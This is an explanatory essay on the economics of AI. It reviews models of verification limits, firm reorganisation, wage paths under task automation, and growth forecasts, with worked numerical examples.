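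Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates junior jobs trains fewer future checkers. Meanwhile, senior staff turn their experience into data that helps train their replacements. Ide and Talamàs miss this effect because they hold each person's knowledge fixed.

Firms may use unverified AI anyway, because they keep the gains from deploying an agent while customers or the public may bear much of the losses when it fails. Measured output could then rise quickly even though some of it is worthless or harmful.

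### Would AI checkers remove the limit?

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI is a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the agent and the checker may share the same blind spots.

The value of adding checkers depends on whether they make independent mistakes. Suppose agents make errors in 200 of 1,000 pieces of work and each checker misses 10% of errors. One checker lets 20 errors through. A second that fails independently reduces the number to two, and a third almost eliminates them. If all the checkers miss the same errors, 20 get through however many checkers the firm adds.

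Evidence from freelance projects supports the warning. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge matched people's pass rate for older systems but passed far too much work from newer ones. But people are also a weak standard, since they often misjudged agents' work in the small experiment with a chat interface. An imperfect checker can still be better than a tired employee, and an AI critic did improve agents' work on the Remote Labor Index.

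In some fields, software can check work mechanically, but most business work has no such test. The program that checked the formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wasn't prone to the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what they intended, but that takes far less time than reading the proof.

Even where no mechanical test exists, AI checkers can reduce the human time needed for verification. A firm doesn't have to inspect all 10,000 outputs if people can examine a random few hundred and estimate how many errors the checker misses. Human effort then depends much more on how often the firm needs a new estimate than on how much the agents produce. The Center for AI Safety's experience suggests that a firm needs a new estimate whenever the underlying models change. Sampling also works poorly for rare disasters, which a few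 hundred cases are unlikely to include. AI checkers therefore loosen the limit considerably for frequent, low-stakes work but much less for rare, high-stakes decisions.

Taking responsibility for work is separate from checking it, because even a perfect checker can't pay compensation. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell insured results and to derive much of their value from being able to cover losses. But covering losses requires money and a legal entity, and only some human time. If insurers come to trust automated checks, the income from bearing risk could go mainly to the owners of capital, so a shortage of parties able to take responsibility doesn't guarantee well-paid work.

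### Replacing systems instead of tasks

Supervision and checking are part of a firm's wider design, and some economists have long argued that firms benefit from computers mainly when they change that design. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used detailed data on American firms and found that information technology, reorganised workplaces and new products reinforce one another. The technology had a larger effect on the demand for labour when firms also reorganised.

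Bresnahan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects*, applies this argument to AI. He argues that the AI systems that earned the most money at the time, which matched consumers with products or served as user interfaces, didn't take over tasks from people. Amazon's recommendation engine didn't replace staff who used to choose products for each of millions of visitors. Substitution happens between whole systems of production. A customer who buys from a website doesn't go to a shop, so the website replaces the shop's assistants, shelves and tills together. According to Bresnahan, such changes depend at least as much on what the new system offers customers as on its cost.

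If he is right, task-based forecasts miss an important part of the effect. Acemoglu's formula counts savings on tasks that people already do, so it leaves out recommendation engines. Exposure scores have a similar gap, since a shop assistant may do few tasks suited to AI and still lose the job to a website.

The claim that AI doesn't replace people in single tasks has become outdated since 2021. Epoch AI, for example, now partly automates its chart-making. But the argument that the largest gains require a new system is still plausible, and it helps explain why adoption has been slow. At an August 2024 forum recorded in Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bresnahan estimated that about 6% of American companies had an AI application that their management knew of. Most of the successful companies had gone digital before AI arrived. The economist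 Carol Corrado, another speaker, added that a firm can copy a rival's software almost for free but has to collect its own data.

#### When one decision affects another

Bresnahan predicted that AI would spread first in modular organisations, where one part can change without disturbing the rest, and where mistakes do little harm. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models this prediction and finds an important exception.

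In their example, a retailer decides what to recommend to a customer and what to stock. Its return is:

return = m × (α × right + γ × matched) + (1 − m) × β × right × matched

"Right" equals one if the recommendation suits the customer, and "matched" equals one if the stock fits the recommendation. Each is zero otherwise. The parameter m runs from zero, when neither decision is worth anything without the other, to one, when the retailer is fully modular. The rewards are α for a good recommendation alone, γ for matching stock alone, and β for getting both right in an interdependent firm.

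Let α be $40, γ $20 and β $100, and suppose the bestseller is the right recommendation half the time. Before the cost of communication, the average returns are:

| | Modular retailer (m = 1) | Interdependent retailer (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, always recommend the bestseller | $40 | $50 |
| AI chooses the recommendation, but the stock manager doesn't know it | $50 | $50 |
| AI chooses the recommendation and the stock manager knows it | $60 | $100 |

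AI makes a retailer's recommendations better but less predictable, so a stock manager who still prepares for the bestseller is wrong half the time. When stocking and recommendation decisions depend closely on each other, these errors cancel the whole benefit of AI. But this type of retailer gains the most if it also changes how its managers communicate.

Agrawal and colleagues compare the modular case to Amazon, whose customers may accept an imperfect suggestion because ordering is convenient. The interdependent case resembles Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes for people, sends them, and earns nothing from items they return. In an earlier draft, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level* (2020), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb imagine an Amazon that predicts demand well enough to ship goods before anyone orders them. Amazon would then have to merge recommendation and delivery,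 which it now keeps separate.

A trial that gives AI only one of two interdependent decisions in a firm could therefore find no benefit, even where a redesign would double the return. If one agent made both decisions, managers would not need to communicate about them, so agents may make such redesigns easier. Later data on firms that reorganise can test this more directly than the model.

### Organisations that AI designs

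In all of these models, people or market competition select among forms of organisation that the economist listed in advance. Ide and Talamàs allow five kinds of firm. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, AI only predicts the right choice for one decision, and Catalini and colleagues expect people to set the goals and check the results. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) compare the costs of people and AI at each level of a hierarchy and show when AI would make the hierarchy flatter. But they take the tasks as given and acknowledge that they don't fully model how exceptions move up the hierarchy or who is accountable for decisions.

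Some existing AI teams don't fit these lists. None of Ide and Talamàs's five firms uses AI as both worker and expert, because the AI expert would know only what the AI worker already knew. Yet the Datadog engineer described Fable 5.2 as coordinating faster models that gathered information for it. An extension of Ide and Talamàs's model may explain why this can make sense. In it, weaker AI can remain in use alongside stronger AI if it needs much less computing power. A strong AI system could then handle the problems that many weaker ones can't solve, giving a firm the advantages of a knowledge hierarchy without people in either role.

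An AI system that designed the organisation could also reduce the main obstacle in Bresnahan's argument, the time firms need to find a better system and rebuild themselves around it. It might compare many designs in simulation, or help to start a new firm with no old structure to dismantle. Customers' habits, legal duties and the need to collect data would still slow the change. We cannot estimate from these models how much time AI could save, because none includes the cost of discovering a new form of organisation.

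## Do task models still work when every task can be automated?

An agent that invents a new way of working doesn't fit a model with tasks such as "prepare financial reports", but it fits better if the tasks are much smaller. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) build a task model from elementary operations and follow it to full automation, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The model still gives clear results at that point, but those results depend on how hard the remaining human work is for machines, which nobody can measure.

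### Making tasks smaller

O*NET lists "teach theories, principles, and methods of economics" as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh divide it into many "atomistic" tasks, such as recalling a theory, preparing slides, answering a question, noticing students' expressions and grading an exercise. They argue that these operations rely on basic brain functions and never change, so a redesigned job only combines them differently. For example, the seemingly new task of prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer, judging it and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before ChatGPT.

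This is the strongest defence of the task model against agents that reorganise work. An agent that merges several tasks or removes a handover still uses operations from the same list. (The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti deal with the problem differently, by letting machines do old tasks through new procedures.)

However, this defence is incomplete because the amount of each operation a firm needs can change even if the list of operations doesn't. For example, a firm that lets AI complete a chain of steps needs less checking for each product. Korinek and Suh hold the proportions of operations fixed, so an economist would have to know the new proportions before applying their model to a redesigned workflow.

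Smaller tasks are also harder to observe. Accountants can tell O*NET whether they prepare reports, but no survey counts elementary operations or measures how hard each one is for a machine. Korinek and Suh rank these operations by the computing power a machine would need to perform them, and assume how many there are at each level of difficulty.

### Why wages rise and then fall

In the model, machines can do every task below a difficulty threshold, and only people can do the rest. The threshold rises steadily as computing improves. The tasks combine through the CES formula with σ below one, so every task is essential.

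Let Φ (phi) be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. If σ is 0.5, and a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do, then:

output: Y = 1 ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

wage = [Y × (1 − Φ) ÷ L]²

These formulas apply while people are scarcer in their tasks than machines are in theirs. With nine machines for each worker, they give the following results up to the point where machines can do 90% of tasks:

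| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 67% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first, automation puts plentiful machines to use and lets people concentrate on the work that limits output. Once more than 68% of tasks are automated, too many people compete for too few tasks. At 90%, each human task gets as much labour as each automated task gets machine time, so people are no longer scarce relative to machines. If machines could do more than that, some people would go back to automated tasks and earn only what a machine earns.

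Wages collapse while a tenth of all tasks still need people. An essential human task is a weak link only if too few people are available to do it, so the continued need for people doesn't guarantee them good pay.

Economists disagree about whether automation has already passed the level that maximises wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines initially do 61% of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. With that much capital, wages peak when machines do 58% of tasks, so more automation without more investment would lower wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that maximises wages, so further automation should raise them. Their estimate is better evidence about the present, since Korinek and Suh chose their starting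 values for illustration.

### The race between automation and investment

New machines can prevent the fall in wages. If machines can do 90% of tasks and their number doubles from nine to 18 per worker, the wage rises from 1.0 to 3.3. With unlimited machines it would reach 100, or 10,000 if machines could do 99% of tasks. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1.0 however many there are, because workers lose everything they gained from being the only ones who could do the last tasks.

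What happens in the long run depends on whether human work ever runs out. If difficulty has an upper bound, perhaps because the brain's own computing power is finite, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people save. If difficulty is unbounded, machines might take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year without ever finishing. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the result then depends on that percentage:

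- **Below 9% a year**, wages grow twice as fast as automation proceeds, so automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year raises wages by 2% a year.
- **Between 9% and 18%**, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down because investment can't keep up.
- **Above 18%**, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

Investment may depend on wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that rapid automation can reduce the income from which workers save, and with it the money for further automation. This constraint disappears once the owners of machines save enough to finance further automation themselves.

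### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. They take the dates for full automation from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was five to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
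| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then the rest slowly | Later grows in line with wages | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the starting values in these simulations, wages fall to about 36% of their initial level when they collapse. In the simulated bout of automation, they recover because investment catches up and workers become scarce again in the remaining tasks.

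The 18% growth rate follows almost directly from the assumption that capital in a fully automated economy produces half its own value in output every year. If it produced 30%, growth would be 8%. Whether wages rise or fall also depends on what the model includes. If a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and reach the level of machine earnings after 25. But if AI also automates research, rising productivity increases what both machines and people earn, so wages can grow again after a collapse.

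### How hard is the remaining work?

In the unbounded case, the speed of automation depends on how fast AI improves, which forecasters can track, and on how quickly the number of tasks falls as difficulty rises, which they have to guess. Forecasts based on computing power have the same problem. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, has to rely on an assumption about how much work a given amount of compute can automate.

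The best available evidence comes from larger tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks based on O*NET. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

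AI had some chance of success at most of the tasks, and its improvement was broad and gradual. This fits poorly with a sharp threshold between tasks that machines can and cannot do. The study also covers only text tasks that a language model can attempt, so it does not measure the hardest human work, on which wages depend in Korinek and Suh's model.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind recommends assuming that AI will take over more tasks gradually and unpredictably, because technology has repeatedly automated tasks that experts thought it couldn't. The history of the routine and nonroutine categories supports him. But his assumption doesn't specify how fast this will happen, and a small difference in speed can determine whether wages rise or collapse.

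### Wages when compute can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, avoids the problem by assuming that AI can eventually do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that doubling all compute and labour doubles output, but he does not need to specify a distribution of difficulty or a particular value of σ.

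He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, is essential for continued growth. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or, he suggests, academic economics.

As compute grows, machines eventually do every bottleneck task, either alone or alongside people. A bottleneck task done only by people would hold back everything else, so its value would rise until it was worth spending compute on. Some supplementary work may stay with people because compute has more valuable uses.

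If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Before full automation, people and machines multiply each other's value, but in this formula they simply add up. A worker contributes only the compute that he or she saves, so:

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

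Suppose an accountant can do bookkeeping or audits. Replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes two hours on an AI chip, and replacing an hour of auditing takes ten. If a chip produces $4 of output an hour, the accountant should audit and will earn $40 an hour. In an economy with one million such accountants, adding chips has these effects:

| Chips | Output per hour | Accountant's hourly wage | Labour share |
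|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $160 million | $40 | 25% |
| 300 million | $1.2 billion | $40 | 3% |
| 30 billion | $120 billion | $40 | 0.03% |

The wage stays at $40 while output grows 750-fold, so the labour share tends to zero.

Better algorithms don't necessarily lower the wage. If AI needs half as much compute for every kind of work, each chip produces twice as much, and five chip-hours are worth as much as ten were before. The wage falls if AI becomes more efficient at auditing but not at other work.

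The cost of computing also limits wages in supplementary work. If replacing an hour of a musician's performance would take ten chip-hours, costing $40, the musician must earn less than $40 an hour, because otherwise it would pay to use the chips.

The lower limit on wages in Restrepo's model is not a feature of every task model. In *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017), a new type of capital takes over the tasks in which machines used to make people more productive, and wages decline to zero.

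#### How soon would the labour share fall?

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much compute as the brain provides, the work of eight billion people would be worth 80,000 to eight million times the compute that now exists. Computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times before machines earned half of all income.

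Restrepo assumes this growth in compute. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that it will be easy. The performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. For language models, better algorithms contributed as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold gain. If progress in both slows, more compute will require proportionally higher spending, and firms may keep employing people for work that AI could do.

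Thompson and colleagues also cite the computer vision study behind Acemoglu's 23% figure. The study found that some human work would stay cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Aghion and Bunel calculated that, at that rate, about 80% of exposed tasks would be worth automating within a decade. Full automation could therefore take a long time even if most of the disruption came early.

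### Gradual or sudden losses

How wages reach their final level depends on whether compute or AI's abilities limit automation. Suppose abilities are the limit, so that chips are plentiful at $4 an hour but no model can audit, and scarce human auditors earn $100 an hour. If a new model learns to do an hour of an auditor's work in ten chip-hours, firms can replace the auditor for $40 an hour, and the auditor's pay immediately falls to $40.

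Now suppose AI can already audit, but chips are so scarce that an hour on one costs $12. Replacing an auditor would cost $120, so firms don't do it. As the supply of chips grows and the price falls to $10, firms start replacing auditors. From then on, the auditor's pay falls gradually with the price of compute, reaching $40 when a chip-hour costs $4. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise throughout the transition when scarce compute limits its pace, even though some workers lose income for a time, but they can jump up or down when the limit is AI's abilities.

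Korinek and Suh examine a mixture of these cases, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks but nobody has built the necessary chips yet. People keep doing the tasks at first. Wages fall as chips arrive, then rise again once machines do all of those tasks and further investment makes the remaining human work more valuable. Thompson and colleagues also expect a mixture, because the compute needed and the pace of new algorithms vary greatly between types of work.

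### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo concludes that total wages after full automation will be at least as high as before. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they will be paid at least that much to stay outside it.

This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage at full automation equals the wage without any machines, as the first and last rows of the earlier wage table show. People today earn more than that because existing machines make their scarce work more valuable, and full automation removes this advantage. Thompson and colleagues likewise argue that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit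 workers.

The zone without AI would also need land, energy and materials. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin object that AI might use up these resources first. Benzell adds that investors might stop building tools for people because machines offer a better return. Restrepo concedes that his argument about wages fails if other resources are scarce, but replies that the total income from wages and those resources would still rise. That increase would help workers only if they owned some of the resources.

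Total wages can also hide large differences between workers. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a shrinking group of highly skilled people earns ever more, while everyone else earns what it would cost to use a machine instead. Edhan and Hellman treat jobs as bundles of tasks and find that total labour income can fall because fewer jobs need a person, while average pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises.

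### What if AI can do new tasks immediately?

Reinstatement protected workers in the past because people were the first to do new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have a comparative advantage in these tasks in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, an early draft of their theory. In the published version, *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), they find that automation and new tasks can stay in balance, because automation makes labour cheaper and so encourages firms to create work for people. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages, firms eventually automate every task.

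How much new tasks help workers depends on how long people do them before AI can. Suppose new tasks equal to 2% of all work appear each year. If people do each one for 20 years, the new tasks still done by people make up 40% of all work. If AI can do them after one year, that share is 2%. New tasks can therefore keep appearing at the same rate and raise output without helping workers much.

This period might become shorter if new tasks only recombine old operations, which Korinek and Suh call elementary tasks. AI that can already do the operations may need little time to learn the combination. Prompt engineering is again an example, since some agents now write instructions for other models.

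*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) measures reinstatement by the number of new human tasks for each automated one. Historical estimates put this ratio at about 1 in the United States between 1947 and 1987, and about 0.5 between 1987 and 2017. In the paper's most extreme scenario, the ratio is zero and the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Solving the paper's equations with a ratio of 0.5, and leaving out unemployment, gives a labour share of about 55%. The assumption about new tasks therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds a similar sensitivity over a longer period, with a labour share of about 40% if there are no new tasks for people and 60% if new tasks fully offset automation.

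Even after full automation, a new task could raise pay if people are unusually good at it compared with AI. In Restrepo's model, an accountant could earn up to $60 an hour instead of $40 by learning a task where AI needs 15 chip-hours to replace an hour of the accountant's work. But pay would rise only once, then again stop rising with output.

### Work that people want humans to do

Restrepo's result changes if customers insist on a human, but he argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. For instance, an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available might be better than a human one, even if some patients would otherwise prefer a person.

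Thompson and colleagues reply that it is hard to imagine AI replacing athletes, because sport's value comes from human struggle and achievement. They add that output can keep growing without AI athletes if AI can do enough other work. The economy could therefore behave much as Restrepo describes without automating everything.

Wages depend mainly on how much people spend on such work as they get richer. If they always spend 5% of their income on services that only humans can provide, the labour share can't fall below 5%, and pay rises with output. In the economy with 30 billion chips, one million workers would then earn about $6,000 an hour instead of $40. If people instead want only a fixed number of concerts and matches, and won't keep paying more for them, the labour share still tends to zero. Benzell thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the labour share will fall below 1% within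 a century of AGI, partly because some services, such as religious ceremonies, may always require a person.

Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Humans currently do much of this work, but the trend doesn't show whether customers want a person to do it or just want the service.

Society could also reserve some work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted to maximise wage growth would start holding back automation in year 14. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually almost everything it could have produced.

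Such protection may not last. If AI judges prove clearly fairer than human judges, people may struggle to justify keeping the humans. And if robot priests become indistinguishable from people, worshippers who want a human priest may not know whether they have one.

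## What do growth models predict?

Korinek and Suh assume a rate at which machines take over tasks, while growth models are meant to explain that rate. In these models, part of an economy's output pays for research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research itself. This loop can make growth accelerate without limit, but the tasks that still need people slow it down. In the most detailed model so far, these tasks delay any explosion in growth for decades.

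### From automated production to automated research

Economists have used tasks to study growth since 1998, when Joseph Zeira published a model in which machines gradually replace workers. In its simplest form, σ equals one and every task has the same weight, so that:

growth in output per worker = growth in technology ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

If technology improves by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of tasks, and by 3% when they do two-thirds. Capital's share of income also rises as machines do more tasks. But Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even though electricity, engines and computers automated a lot of work in that time.

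*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) explains the difference by setting σ below one. Automation then raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks, but also lowers it by making their output so cheap that people spend less of their income on it. Growth and the capital share can therefore stay steady while automation continues. The underlying problem is Baumol's cost disease, in which activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of total spending, so growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

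Aghion and colleagues also apply the task model to research. Machines can take over some of the work of producing ideas, but the tasks left to people can slow the rest, as in a factory or an office.

### Why full automation could make growth explode

As long as people are essential, adding machines brings diminishing returns, because each machine has fewer people to work with. Once machines can do everything, twice as many machines produce twice as much:

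output = machine productivity × machines

growth in machines = share of output invested × machine productivity − depreciation

Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, machines lose 5% of their value each year, and each machine produces 40% of its own value a year. The number of machines and output both then grow by 3% a year. If new ideas double machine productivity, growth rises to 11%, and another doubling raises it to 27%.

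While people do the research, the number of researchers limits how often such doublings occur. If machines do the research too, a larger economy can produce ideas faster, and those ideas make the economy grow faster. Unless new ideas become too hard to find, output in the model becomes infinite on a particular date. Real output can't be infinite, so growth would keep accelerating only until it ran into a limit that the model leaves out, such as energy or land.

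Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* concludes from Aghion and colleagues' work that automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if the automation is complete. Some newer models weaken this condition. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In that model, the human share of tasks can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

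### Jones and Tonetti's model

To find out how fast automation has actually advanced, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a task model to American data. Their production function is:

Y = Z × [ Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, the α terms are weights, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better products. As in the standard model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but they can improve at different rates in every task.

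Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks. They define tasks broadly enough that each has always existed, such as tilling the soil, and treat the ox and the tractor as new procedures for doing it. They avoid adding tasks because, when every task is essential, one more can reduce output. The model therefore has no reinstatement effect, in which people take on newly created tasks.

They set σ at 0.3, partly because estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour put an upper limit on it. Another reason is that computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above one, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. These figures, published in 2024, predate much of the recent spending on AI.

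#### Which tasks do machines take next?

Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that remain with people. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People are slow at arithmetic but can cross a crowded room without thinking. Because every task is essential, the most labour goes to the tasks people do slowly, and machines tend to take over those tasks first.

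Automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises their measured productivity even if they don't get better at any of them. The assumption sets a minimum for this effect, so the remaining growth is the most that human improvement and other sources could have contributed.

#### Asking ChatGPT about the past

No official statistics record how many tasks machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but decided that this would take too long and that keeping the assistants' methods consistent would be difficult. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed the essential tasks in each industry, including "engine assembly" and "windshield installation" for carmaking, and estimated how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. The results for American private business were:

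| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Their share of tasks more than doubled between 1950 and 2000, while capital's share of income barely changed, as Aghion and colleagues' theory predicts.

The 81% figure is surprisingly high for an economy in which most adults work. The instructions for the car industry cover only tasks that existed in 1950, so a list made this way leaves out work people have taken up since. The figure therefore probably overstates how much of today's work machines do.

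### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

In the model, the moment when a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. TFP growth therefore consists of a baseline and a boost from machines:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

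For private business since 1950, this gives approximately 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker when it is installed is twice as good as the worker 20 years later.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Their output would have become so plentiful that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and the boost to growth from better machines would have disappeared with it. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. Better machines therefore contributed to growth mainly because they kept taking on new tasks.

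The exact percentage is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which implies that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The estimate is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half as high, machines need only have improved 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the method no longer shows that freezing automation would have slowed productivity growth much. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The calculation also assumes that machines and people would have improved just as fast without new automation, although researchers who couldn't automate new tasks would presumably have worked on something else.

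The idea that switching brings no immediate gain fits gradual automation better than it fits AI agents. Suppose agents suddenly become able to do work that makes up 5% of an economy's costs, at 40% of the previous price. By Hulten's theorem, productivity rises by about 3% at once. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that automation can cause such jumps when it isn't smooth, but their accounting leaves the jumps out.

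### What would unlimited software be worth?

Jones and Tonetti use a simple calculation to show how strongly weak links can limit an entire economy. Suppose AI could supply unlimited amounts of everything that software does today. Let S be the output of software tasks and N the output of all other tasks. With σ at one half, the production function becomes:

1/Y = a/S + b/N

Here a and b are weights. In a competitive market, the price of software equals the extra output that one more unit produces, which is a·(Y/S)². Software's share of total income, s, is its price times its quantity, divided by output:

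s = a·(Y/S)² × S ÷ Y = a·Y/S

Therefore a/S equals s/Y, and the other term, b/N, must equal (1 − s)/Y. If software becomes unlimited, a/S falls to zero and only the other term remains:

1/new output = (1 − s)/Y

new output = Y × 1/(1 − s)

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would therefore multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For other values of σ below one, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ):

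| Income share of the tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) is a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it. It reports that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%, the figure the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

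The 2% in the software example covers what the software industry sells today. An AI agent that does an accountant's job is also software, but it belongs in the calculation for cognitive labour, where the gains are much larger.

Even for cognitive labour, the formula understates the possible gain, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed and so leaves the replaced workers idle. Suppose that half of all workers do cognitive work, that σ is 0.3, and that after automation they all move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the existing workers. Output then rises by 48% instead of 19%. Few accountants could become electricians that easily, so the true figure would lie between the two. The calculation also leaves out new ideas that AI might produce, which Jones and Tonetti include in their forecasts.

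### Two forecasts

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that a fixed share of output pays for research and that ideas become harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines gradually become cheaper than people for more tasks.

They consider two speeds. In one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as in the computer industry. The numbers have changed from version to version:

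| Version | If history continues | If all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | Output 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060 | None |
| March 2026 draft | Output 3% above trend by 2040 and 13% by 2060, with growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Growth of almost 10% a year by 2040 and infinite income shortly before 2060 |
| May 2026 slides | Output 4% above trend by 2040 and 15% by 2060 | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |

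The May figures come from a lecture by Jones, who calls the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post from July, also reports growth of 13% by 2040, with σ now at 0.2. A lower σ would normally slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti have probably changed other inputs too.

The faster case starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical rate, so the length of the delay is more informative than the calendar dates. Even when every machine improves as fast as computers have, it takes about 40 years to automate most of the weak links and set off the growth explosion.

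#### Does the last human task matter?

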